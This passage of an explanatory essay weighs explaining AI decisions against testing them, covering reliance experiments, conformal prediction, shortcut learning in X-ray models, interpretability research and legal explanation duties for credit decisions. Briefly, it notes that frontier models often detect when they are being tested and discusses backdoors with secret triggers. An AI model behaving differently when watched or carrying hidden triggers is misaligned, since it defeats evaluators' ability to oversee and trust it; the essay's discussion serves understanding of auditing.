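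These results are also indirect evidence about AI2. Varying the inputs of the two-feature model would reveal that a bathroom adds $350,000 and a square foot $1,000, which the formula already showed participants. They could predict how the output would respond to the inputs, as Kott and colleagues want, but this didn't help them decide when to rely on the model. But working out the formula for themselves might have a different effect. A buyer who adds two bathrooms to a tiny apartment and sees the predicted price rise by $700,000 may notice the absurdity that others missed in a table of numbers. The participants were also members of the public, not specialists with years of experience.

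### Showing how confident the AI is

Confidence scores change how much people trust an AI from one case to the next. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In each of 40 cases, people made their own prediction and could then switch to the AI's. They relied on the AI considerably more when they were shown that its confidence was above 80%, but about equally in all cases when they weren't shown its confidence.

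This looks like appropriate reliance, but their final predictions were no more accurate. People alone were right 65% of the time and the AI was right 75% of the time. The AI was also more accurate than people at every level of confidence, even the lowest. For example, someone who would be right half the time should still follow an AI that is only 55% sure. When the AI was very confident, people mostly agreed with it already, so relying on it more could add little accuracy. People can use a confidence score to judge when the AI is likely to be wrong, but they also need to know whether they would do better themselves.

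The experiment included a version in which participants could see the marital status of the person in each case and knew that the AI could not. This made no significant difference, probably because marital status added so little to the AI's accuracy, which was 83% on ordinary test cases without it and 84% with it. Each of the eight versions had only nine participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. A follow-up that replaced the confidence figure with a SHAP-style explanation found no effect on trust or accuracy, but it also had only nine participants.

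A larger experiment with the same census data combined confidence scores with explanations. In *Why not both?* (2025), researchers at the University of Edinburgh and the Alan Turing Institute gave just over 100 people an AI's predictions. Some saw only the predictions, some also saw the AI's confidence, some saw its confidence and how often it recognised high and low earners, and some saw all this plus SHAP explanations. Every group that saw confidence figures was more accurate than the AI alone, which was right 75% of the time, but the group that saw only predictions was not.

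That difference is weaker evidence for confidence figures than it seems. Two of the three groups that saw confidence figures made better guesses even before getting help, and the group that saw only predictions improved more than any other. People improved mainly when they were unsure and the AI was confident. When they were sure and the AI was not, they kept their own answers and their accuracy hardly changed. When both were confident, the AI's help slightly lowered accuracy, but the drop was significant only for people who saw explanations, perhaps because they relied on the AI too much.

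The explanations did help people understand the AI. Those who saw them were better at naming the features that mattered, predicting the AI's output, and choosing which change to a person's details would reverse that output. AI2's controls are meant to reveal such changes. As with the apartment prices, people who understood the model better did not make clearly better decisions.

### Offering a list of possible answers

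Conformal prediction gives people a set of answers that is likely to include the right one. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 450 people. Each person had one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for about a fifth of a second, naming the emotion in a Reddit comment, or saying what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. Each person got no help, the model's three most likely answers, or a conformal set. The conformal sets contained the right answer about as often as the lists of three, but they were shorter on average and grew when the model was less certain.

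On all three tasks, people did better with the sets than with the lists, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. They chose an answer from the set about as often as the sets contained the right one, so they were not trusting the sets blindly. But on two of the tasks, they would have done better by always accepting the model's top answer. In the emotion task, people were right 59% of the time with the sets and 55% with the lists, while the model's top answer was right 67% of the time. The sets helped most when they contained just one answer, which suggests that much of the benefit came from people learning when the model's confidence was high.

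Sets are less helpful when they are long. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, had 600 people label pictures from 1,000 categories. To imitate distribution shift, they distorted many of the pictures with effects such as blur, snow and frost. On distorted pictures that the model still found easy, people were right 90% of the time when they saw its top answer and only 80% of the time with a conformal set. On those it found hard, the results were mixed:

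| Help with hard, distorted pictures | Accuracy where sets averaged 30 labels | Accuracy where sets averaged 91 labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 52% |
| Top answer and its probability | 17% | 41% |
| Top ten answers and their probabilities | 36% | 30% |
| Conformal set | 45% | 51% |

In the last column, people with no help labelled about half the pictures correctly, even though the model was so unsure that its set contained 91 labels. Seeing the sets didn't improve people's accuracy, and the other kinds of help reduced it, apparently because people trusted wrong answers over their own judgment. The researchers suggest that it may be better to show no prediction in such cases. An AI2 system could withhold its prediction, since it can count the labels in the set before anyone sees it.

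In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that the value of these prediction sets is hard to determine because a guarantee about how often they include the true answer has no clear link to people's goals or to how they make decisions.

### How an accurate confidence figure can mislead

A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated and still mislead someone who has her own beliefs. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved this for yes-or-no decisions in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They assume that a rational person who would act at given levels of her own and the AI's confidence would also act if either were higher. They show that in some situations nobody who behaves this way can make the best decisions, even if the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is informative.

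In a made-up example, an AI gives 100 security alerts a 40% chance of being a real attack and another 100 a 60% chance. Exactly 40 alerts in the first group and 60 in the second turn out to be real attacks. The operator sorts the same alerts by whether they look suspicious to her.

| AI's confidence | Looks normal to her | Looks suspicious to her |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 28 of 40 are attacks | 12 of 60 are attacks |
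| 60% | 15 of 50 are attacks | 45 of 50 are attacks |

Her suspicions are slightly informative, since 52% of the alerts she finds suspicious are attacks, compared with 48% of the others. But many attacks come from careful intruders whom neither she nor the AI flags as suspicious. She would get the most alerts right, 156 of the 200, by investigating those that both flag and those that neither flags, and ignoring the rest. Investigating an alert because neither flagged it would be strange, so she is more likely to investigate only those that both flag, which gets 140 right.

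Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measure the conflict by looking for the worst case in which higher confidence goes with a lower chance of the event. If $a$ is the AI's confidence, $h$ the person's and $Y = 1$ means that the event happens, the maximum alignment error is

$$\max_{a \le a',\; h \le h'} \big[P(Y=1 \mid a, h) - P(Y=1 \mid a', h')\big]$$

In the example, the error is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, because an alert that the AI rates at 40% is much less likely to be an attack if the operator finds it suspicious. When the error is zero, the best policy never requires her to act when confidence is lower but hold back when it is higher.

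One remedy is to make the AI's figure accurate for each level of the person's own confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. The software would first ask the operator for her opinion, then show 70%, 20%, 30% or 90%, depending on the cell of the table. She could investigate everything above 50% and get 156 right. The software needs enough past cases in every cell to work out these numbers.

It also helps if people's own confidence rises with their accuracy, as it often does. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), the correlation between people's confidence ratings and their accuracy was 0.48.

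In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested the idea with a card game played by 703 people. A computer drew one card from a pile of 65, and players saw 21 cards from the pile before guessing whether the drawn card was red or black. They then saw a perfectly calibrated AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. For one group, the researchers skewed the visible cards so that players tended to feel less sure of red when the pile held more red cards than the AI's confidence suggested. This group's alignment error was 0.20, compared with 0.06 for players who saw a fair sample.

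When their first guess was not the best one, players in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end up with the best one. These groups also saw different cards, so alignment may not fully explain the difference. Another group provides a fairer comparison because it saw equally skewed cards, but with AI figures adjusted to the players' own confidence. The adjustment cut the alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 but made players only about 2 percentage points more likely to finish with the best guess. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger gain from a finer adjustment with more data. So far, there is stronger evidence that misalignment does harm than that software can repair it.

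### When explanations do help

An explanation can help when it makes an answer quicker to check. Suppose an AI summary of a contract is wrong 10% of the time, and each mistake loses the reader 100 minutes. Checking the summary against the whole contract takes 30 minutes and saves 10 on average, so a sensible reader accepts it unchecked. If the summary points to the clause it relies on, and reading that clause takes 2 minutes and settles whether the summary is right, checking saves her a net 8 minutes on average, so she checks and relies on the summary only when it is right.

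The solutions in OpenAI's prover-verifier game also became easier to check, but highlighted words don't make an AI's answer easier to check. One of Bansal and colleagues' book reviews began with praise and ended badly, and the AI wrongly called it positive with 63% confidence. A highlight on the praise accurately shows what misled the AI, but it gives the reader a reason to stop before the ending. To find the mistake, she has to read the whole review, as she would have without the AI. The written arguments for the logic questions had a similar weakness, because the researchers wrote a plausible one for every answer, right or wrong.

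Explanations can also help someone other than the person making the decision. Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that researchers should judge interpretability work by the decisions it makes possible, and that developers, doctors and policymakers need different things from it. In the apartment experiments, seeing the model's formula made buyers worse at noticing its mistake about a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew the model would make that mistake because they could read the same formula, much as a readable model let doctors find the mistake about asthma.

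The loan officer has a harder problem than the contract reader because nobody can check today whether an applicant will default. An explanation may expose an error in the records, but it can't make the model's answer easy to verify.

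## Can testing take the place of understanding?

The bank can at least record how often its model is right. If the model is right often enough, it may not matter that nobody understands how it works. Medicine has long judged treatments by their results in this way, and the case for testing draws heavily on that example.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They have prescribed lithium for decades, and how it stabilises mood is still uncertain. Alex John London argues that this is normal in medicine. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they have nearly complete models of the forces acting on it. Doctors know far less about the body, so the results of trials are often more reliable than the theories behind the treatments.

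A convincing theory can do harm. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for years because they reasoned that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was wrong. Researchers expected high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped a trial early because the people taking the supplements got more cancer and died more often. London wants hospitals to use an AI system, like a drug, only for the tasks on which it has been shown to work. He warns that patients may go undiagnosed if hospitals choose a less accurate model to get explanations.

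He also argues that the pneumonia model in the asthma case correctly learned who dies under standard care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who would be safe at home. This is a fair point, but someone still had to notice that these were different questions, and the researchers noticed because they could read a rule about asthma. A trial that sent the model's "low-risk" patients home would also have revealed the problem, but perhaps only after some of them had died.

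Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) also prefer validation to current explanation methods in health care. According to Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Ghassemi's group accepts explanations for examining a model's general behaviour but not for guiding decisions about a single patient, because a doctor often can't tell whether the explanation makes sense and falls back on intuition. Cinà and colleagues reply that this problem arises mostly with images. If a saliency map highlights a kidney, the doctor doesn't know whether the network responded to the kidney or to something else in the same spot. If an explanation cites the patient's weight and blood sugar, the doctor knows what those mean and can ask whether they should matter. That seems right, but people in the census experiments also saw explanations in terms they understood, and they didn't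 make clearly better decisions.

Cinà and colleagues call the choice between testing and explaining a false dichotomy, since a hospital can do both. They also doubt the comparison between AI and drugs. Hospitals let only trained specialists operate X-ray machines, because operators have to know something about how the machines work to control their failures, and an AI system may be more like an X-ray machine than a drug. Trials are also slow and expensive, and their patients often differ from the ones doctors treat. An explanation that exposes a model as implausible before a trial starts could make the trial unnecessary.

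A proper trial would also be expensive for the bank. It sees whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its records can't show how many of its refusals were mistakes. To find out, it would have to lend to a random sample of the applicants its model rejects. If their average risk of default is 40% and each loan loses $1,000 on average, 500 loans would cost the bank $500,000. The bank would then know the group's true default rate to within about 4 percentage points, without needing an explanation of the model.

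### Proofs that nobody has read

In mathematics, software can check each answer separately, which is better than relying on a track record. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that there are no gaps between the basic axioms of logic and the conclusion. For instance, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician can write the numbers as $2m$ and $2n$, add them to get $2m + 2n$, and apply a rule that turns this into $2(m+n)$. If she leaves out the rule and nothing else justifies the step, the kernel rejects the proof, even if the conclusion is obvious.

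The kernel checks every proof the same way, regardless of its source. An AI model can produce thousands of bad arguments before a good one, and people can still trust the one that passes without understanding the model or even the proof.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

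$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots$$

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. It states that wherever this function equals zero, apart from a set of well-understood cases, the real part of $s$ is exactly 1/2. The positions of these zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread along the number line.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, certified it. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they ran it through several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof. They also certified the statement being proved, which matters because Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

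Ordinary testing could not have settled the question. Computers had already found trillions of zeros in the right place, but patterns in the prime numbers have failed before, even after holding in every case checked. The logarithmic integral, a formula that estimates how many primes lie below a given number, is too high everywhere anyone has counted them. But John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is also too low infinitely often. The first underestimate is probably near $10^{316}$, which is too large for any computer to ever count up to.

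Yet many mathematicians were not satisfied with a certificate. Hardly anyone had doubted the hypothesis, and a lot of mathematics already assumed it. "We really wanted to know why it was true," James Maynard of the University of Oxford said, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, but he too thought work on the hypothesis could only now begin.

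Mathematicians had hoped for ideas they could use elsewhere. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes Terence Tao, who said months earlier that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to need new mathematics or a new connection between existing fields. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for the proof, also requires more than a certificate. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that the institute's conditions include publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians.

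People may come to understand an AI's result after it has been produced. In October, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says the proof combines many ideas that people had already toyed with but never put together. People could study the finished proof and learn from it, as they did with AlphaZero's chess, and asking for an explanation first would only have delayed it.

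A bank can't check a prediction that an applicant will default the way Lean checks a mathematical proof, because no set of axioms implies the default, and a doctor can't derive a patient's response to a drug by logic alone. Outside mathematics and some kinds of software, people usually have to rely on a sample of past cases. They can measure how often a system was right on those cases, but they can't be certain it will be right on the next one.

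### Recognising the hospital

Even a huge sample can mislead. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia and tested them on new patients from the same hospitals and from different ones.

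A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH did very well on new patients from those two places, with an AUC of 0.931. Its AUC fell to 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

The likely reason is that pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34%) than in the NIH ones (1%). Another network could identify which of the two places an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Some X-rays contained clues to their source, such as the marker that shows the patient's left or right side. A network that learns to recognise Mount Sinai X-rays can raise its pneumonia estimate for all of them without using any evidence from the lungs. Researchers call this a shortcut, meaning a pattern that gives right answers in the test data for a reason that won't hold elsewhere.

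A rule that uses only the hospital an X-ray came from can score well. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from the NIH. AUC is based on random pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In 73% of these pairs, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, so a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai patient higher gets them all right. In another 25%, both patients come from the same place, so the rule can only guess and gets half of them right. That makes an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a rule of this kind, which is higher than the real network's AUC in Indiana.

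They then tested the explanation directly by building training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was in each place. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from the original hospitals. When one place had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the network scored higher at the original hospitals but not in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia. Also, networks trained at a single hospital system did not do significantly worse in Indiana than in the system where they were trained.

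Models that detect Covid-19 from X-rays had the same problem. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems. Models trained on data from a single region also did badly elsewhere, although the researchers had expected such data to contain fewer shortcuts.

Better testing did catch these faults, and a hospital that tries out a model on its own patients before relying on it will catch many others. But Zech and colleagues had to suspect that the hospital was influencing the model's results before they could design the experiment that confirmed it. A drug is also easier to test in one respect, because an aspirin tablet is the same in Indiana as in New York, while a model's inputs change with the scanner, the staff and the mix of patients.

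### Disasters too rare to sample

Some failures are so rare that a test will probably miss them. Suppose a security system's advice is usually good, but once in 10,000 cases it would shut down a power station. If each test case is independent and has a chance $p$ of triggering the failure, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ cases is

$$(1-p)^n$$

Suppose a system shuts down once in every 10,000 uses on average. The chance that it gets through 1,000 test cases without a shutdown is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90%. An organisation that then uses it 50,000 times should expect about five shutdowns.

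To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $p$, testers need about $3/p$ cases without a failure, the number $n$ at which $(1-p)^n$ falls to 0.05. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases, and ruling out 1 in a million takes about 3 million. The cases must also resemble the ones the system will meet in use. Developers can speed up testing by simulating emergencies, but they can simulate only the kinds they think of, and an intruder may look for one they missed.

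Recent frontier models also often detect signs that they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests is a weaker guide to what they will do in use.

### What does looking inside add?

Knowing how a model works can help testers decide where to look for faults. OpenAI's researchers had examined the inner workings of their weight-sparse network, so they suspected that it would make errors on long lists. Someone who tested the same network only on short lists could have missed the fault for years.

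The advantage could be greatest for faults that someone has hidden on purpose. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it meets a secret trigger. If the trigger is a particular eight-digit number, a million random tries have a 1% chance of hitting it. Orgad and colleagues ask whether anyone can audit a model for backdoors through black-box testing alone. But they admit that using interpretability to show that a model contains no dangerous mechanism is also largely an unsolved problem, even when the model's weights are public.

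Their paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, spells out how to judge interpretability research by the decisions it makes possible. Work that explains or analyses a model is "actionable" if its findings inform actions towards some goal outside interpretability, and the actions have to be decisions that people would not have made otherwise. They grade this along two dimensions:

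- **Concreteness** is how precisely the work spells out an action. "This could inform safety research" ranks near the bottom, and a full specification that an engineer could follow ranks at the top.
- **Validation** is how good the evidence is that the action helps. An untested idea ranks at the bottom, and a systematic evaluation that shows a benefit outside interpretability ranks at the top.

Orgad and colleagues rate research on how specific its recommendations are and how well they have been tested. A paper can do well on the first and badly on the second if, for example, it gives exact instructions for making a model cheaper to run but never tries them. Orgad and colleagues rate the AlphaZero study highly on both, because it tested its findings on grandmasters. They also rate Anthropic's 2025 safety audit of Claude highly on both. That audit included an analysis of the model's internal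 activations.

Orgad and colleagues use "actionable" to describe research that someone can act on, often a developer who changes the model. For example, the bank's engineers might find that the model misreads part-time incomes and fix the problem. In AI2, the word instead describes a system whose recommendations help an operator decide what to do. Orgad and colleagues also separate their sense from "actionable explainability", an older field concerned with telling people what to change to get a different result, as when the bank tells the refused applicant that a higher income would have got her the loan.

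Orgad and colleagues give good examples of research that passes. Influence functions estimate how much each training example helped or harmed a model. A robotics team used them to find harmful demonstrations, and matched or beat the best previous results with 33% of the original training data. Research on how language models pick up patterns from their prompts identified a mechanism that an older type of network lacked, which influenced the design of a newer type called Mamba.

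They say such successes are a fairly small share of the literature. Other researchers cite interpretability papers mostly for their ideas and seldom credit them with changing how anyone trains or builds a model. Many studies test small models on predicting a single word. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who complained that the work was not actionable enough.

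### Steering a language model

If researchers understand what a network's internal signals mean, they should be able to control it by changing them. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with simpler ones in *AxBench*, using two of Google's open models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The task was to make a model mention a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to unrelated requests. They tested 500 concepts at each of four places in the two networks.

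The simplest method is prompting, which just means adding an instruction to the request. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples that contain the concept. Methods based on interpretability instead look for a direction $w$ in the network's internal state $h$ that represents the concept, and push the state that way as the model writes:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha w$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how hard to push. One way to find $w$ is to take the average internal state for texts that contain the concept and subtract the average for texts that don't. Another is to use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each internal state from a few features out of a dictionary of thousands. It finds the features without labelled examples, and a language model then describes each feature.

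A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept ($c$), whether it responded to the request ($r$) and whether it was fluent ($f$). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

An answer that scores 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5 overall, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. This scoring penalizes steering, because stronger steering made the models worse at following their instructions.

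| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detecting the concept (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning internal states (LoReFT) | 0.741 | – |
| Fine-tuning with a small add-on (LoRA) | 0.615 | – |
| Direction trained to detect and steer (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |

Prompting was clearly better than the interpretability methods at steering the models, and its lead was much larger on the bigger model. For a task like getting a chatbot to mention a bridge, simply asking it to appears to work better.

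The methods that use the model's internals did better at detection. The difference in averages scored highest at recognising whether a text contained a concept, though a simple word-counting program came close, with 0.914. Good detection didn't guarantee good steering. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose a better feature from the sparse autoencoder's dictionary, the autoencoder's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but its steering score fell slightly.

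The sparse autoencoder may have done poorly partly because its features were badly labelled. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic descriptions tended to be about particular words and to miss more abstract ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled features with a supervised method and report that sparse autoencoders then came close to LoRA on the same benchmark. That is a big improvement, but LoRA was well behind prompting in the original results.

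LoReFT, the runner-up, could be credited to either side. AxBench counts it as fine-tuning, while Orgad and colleagues list the technique behind it among the successes of interpretability, because findings about how networks represent concepts inspired it. Understanding may help indirectly like this more often than a benchmark can show.

AxBench also tests only one use of understanding. A person who writes a prompt already knows what she wants the model to do. Nobody looking at the pneumonia records would have told a model to ignore the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk, because nobody knew about the rule until someone read it. A fairer test of what looking inside a model adds would measure whether it finds faults that people weren't looking for, and whether it finds them sooner than ordinary testing with the same time and money.

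### Does the research have to be useful?

David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, defended curiosity-driven research in a 2025 essay. According to Orgad and colleagues, he argued that nobody can yet predict which techniques will lead to useful insights, so it would be a mistake to pursue only those with an obvious application.

One of Orgad and colleagues' own examples supports him. In 2021, researchers proposed that some layers of a language model work like a memory, in which certain patterns in the text call up stored information. The paper recommended no action, so it ranks low on both of Orgad and colleagues' dimensions. A year later, other researchers used the idea to edit single facts in a model without retraining it, and that work ranks high on both. A funder who insisted on usefulness in 2021 might have turned down the first project and so never got the second.

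Orgad and colleagues say they don't disagree with Bau. They want the field to keep track of what its findings make possible, without requiring every project to produce practical results immediately. But they say that developers who mainly want better models need decisive evidence that interpretability works better than the alternatives with little extra effort, and that many lines of research don't yet have that evidence.

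Some researchers at AI companies have moved in the same direction. In 2025, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and his colleagues argued for a "pragmatic" approach, working on specific problems instead of only trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They suggested measuring progress with proxy tasks, which are stand-ins for goals that are hard to measure directly. For example, one team could plant a fault in the bank's model, and two others could race to find it, one by examining the network's internals and the other by testing its outputs.

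## What explanations does the law require?

The law may entitle an applicant to know why the bank turned her down, even if the bank has tested its model thoroughly. European and American laws require companies that supply or use AI systems to explain only certain kinds of decision, so AlphaZero's developers did not have to explain its chess moves. Depending on the law, a company may have to explain how the system works, the main factors behind a decision, or what an output means for the person using it.

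### A phone contract for €10 a month

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect them, such as an automatic refusal of credit. It allows exceptions, for instance where the decision is necessary for a contract, but people can then contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

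Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, partly because the word "explanation" appears only in the law's non-binding preamble. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) described the question as still contested. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people do have this right.

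A mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had weighted certain facts about her equally. But the score it sent her indicated very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

An expert for the Austrian court thought the agency should give CK the formula, her value on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation. The Court of Justice disagreed about the formula, holding that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. However complex the calculation is, the agency has to describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that CK can understand which of her data it used. The Court added that the Austrian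 court could accept as an explanation an account of how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Kott and colleagues proposed something very close to this as an alternative to explanations.

The ruling also affects models that are black boxes only because their owners keep them secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret, but the Court ruled out such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

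A credit agency can owe this explanation even when another company makes the final decision. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. These rights may change, because the European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. In August, Kowalski (2026) reported in *AI Act* that the European Parliament was still considering them.

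### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets separate explanation duties to the companies that use AI systems and to the people those systems affect. Under Article 13, the supplier of a high-risk system must make it transparent enough for its user, which the Act calls the deployer, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The supplier must also provide instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks. This is close to interpretability in the NIST sense, because it concerns what the output means to someone who has to act on it.

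Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets a person affected by a decision ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*, the European Commission's online copy of the text). The right covers systems listed in Annex III, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, except systems for critical infrastructure.

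Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of consumer groups, concludes that the GDPR takes priority where both could apply. If the bank's software refuses the applicant automatically, she would therefore use the GDPR. If a loan officer makes the decision after seeing the model's estimate of 40%, Article 86 may give her the right to an explanation instead.

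The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is an amending law that took effect in July 2026. It postponed Article 13 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Types of system on the market before the cut-off can stay there without meeting the new requirements unless their design changes significantly, so a bank may be able to keep using an old loan model for years.

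It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the date as 2 August 2026. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* supports this, since it postpones only parts of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. However, the postponed part includes the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A bank could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027. An applicant could reply that her right depends only on the list in Annex III. No court seems to have settled this.

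### The American rule on refusing credit

Since the 1970s, long before they used machine learning, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to give a refused applicant its principal reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so a lender cannot just say that the applicant did not reach its qualifying score.

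The official commentary on Regulation B advises that giving an applicant more than four reasons for denying her credit is unlikely to help her. The reasons must be the factors the lender actually used, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why they counted against her. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. It must also give the real reason, such as the age of her car, even if she can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan.

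That last rule counts against the argument that explanations force AI to think like people, because the bank may use a pattern that no loan officer would have thought of, as long as it names the pattern honestly. The bank might still drop the pattern out of embarrassment or fear of a lawsuit, but the duty to give reasons doesn't require it to.

The commentary accepts more than one way of choosing the principal reasons. A lender can compare the applicant with all applicants or with people who only just qualified, and the two comparisons can give different reasons that both describe the model accurately. In the bank's made-up GAM, her missed payment adds 1.0 to her risk score and her income adds 0.8. Suppose the averages for all applicants are 0.1 for missed payments and 0.3 for income. She is worse than average by 0.9 on payments and 0.5 on income, so the bank would give both reasons. But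 people who only just qualified have no missed payments and about the same income as she does, so under that comparison the missed payment is the only reason.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US federal regulator, took the position that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender can't identify the specific reasons for refusing credit. The duty to give those reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on the Bureau's guidance.

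| Rule | Who benefits | What the company must provide | Mechanism, factors or meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | A person subject to an automated decision | The procedure and principles it applied to her data | An outline of the mechanism, though the effect of changing her data may be enough |
| AI Act, Article 13 | A company using a high-risk system | Enough information to interpret and use the output | Mainly the meaning |
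| AI Act, Article 86 | A person affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | The main factors |
| Regulation B | Someone refused credit | The principal reasons | The main factors |

### NIST's voluntary principles

NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which Broniatowski co-wrote, sets a broader standard, but nobody has to follow it:

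- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand them.
- **Explanation accuracy:** they correctly reflect why the system produced the output or how it works.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

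A bank that told the applicant "age of automobile" might comply with Regulation B but fall short of the second principle if she couldn't understand what that meant. The fourth principle concerns when the system should give an answer at all. For instance, a program that identifies birds should report that it found no bird if someone gives it a picture of an apple. A loan model built on records of salaried workers could give no score for a self-employed fisherman and leave the decision to an officer.

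This principle overlaps with AI2's call for a level of confidence. However, AI2 would show the operator a doubtful recommendation along with its low confidence, while NIST would have the system withhold the recommendation. Both approaches need confidence figures that fall when the system meets unfamiliar cases, but often the figures don't fall.

### Telling people what to change

The applicant may care less about why the bank refused her than about how to get a loan next time. Algorithmic recourse is an explanation that tells a person what change would alter the decision. Software can search for the easiest one:

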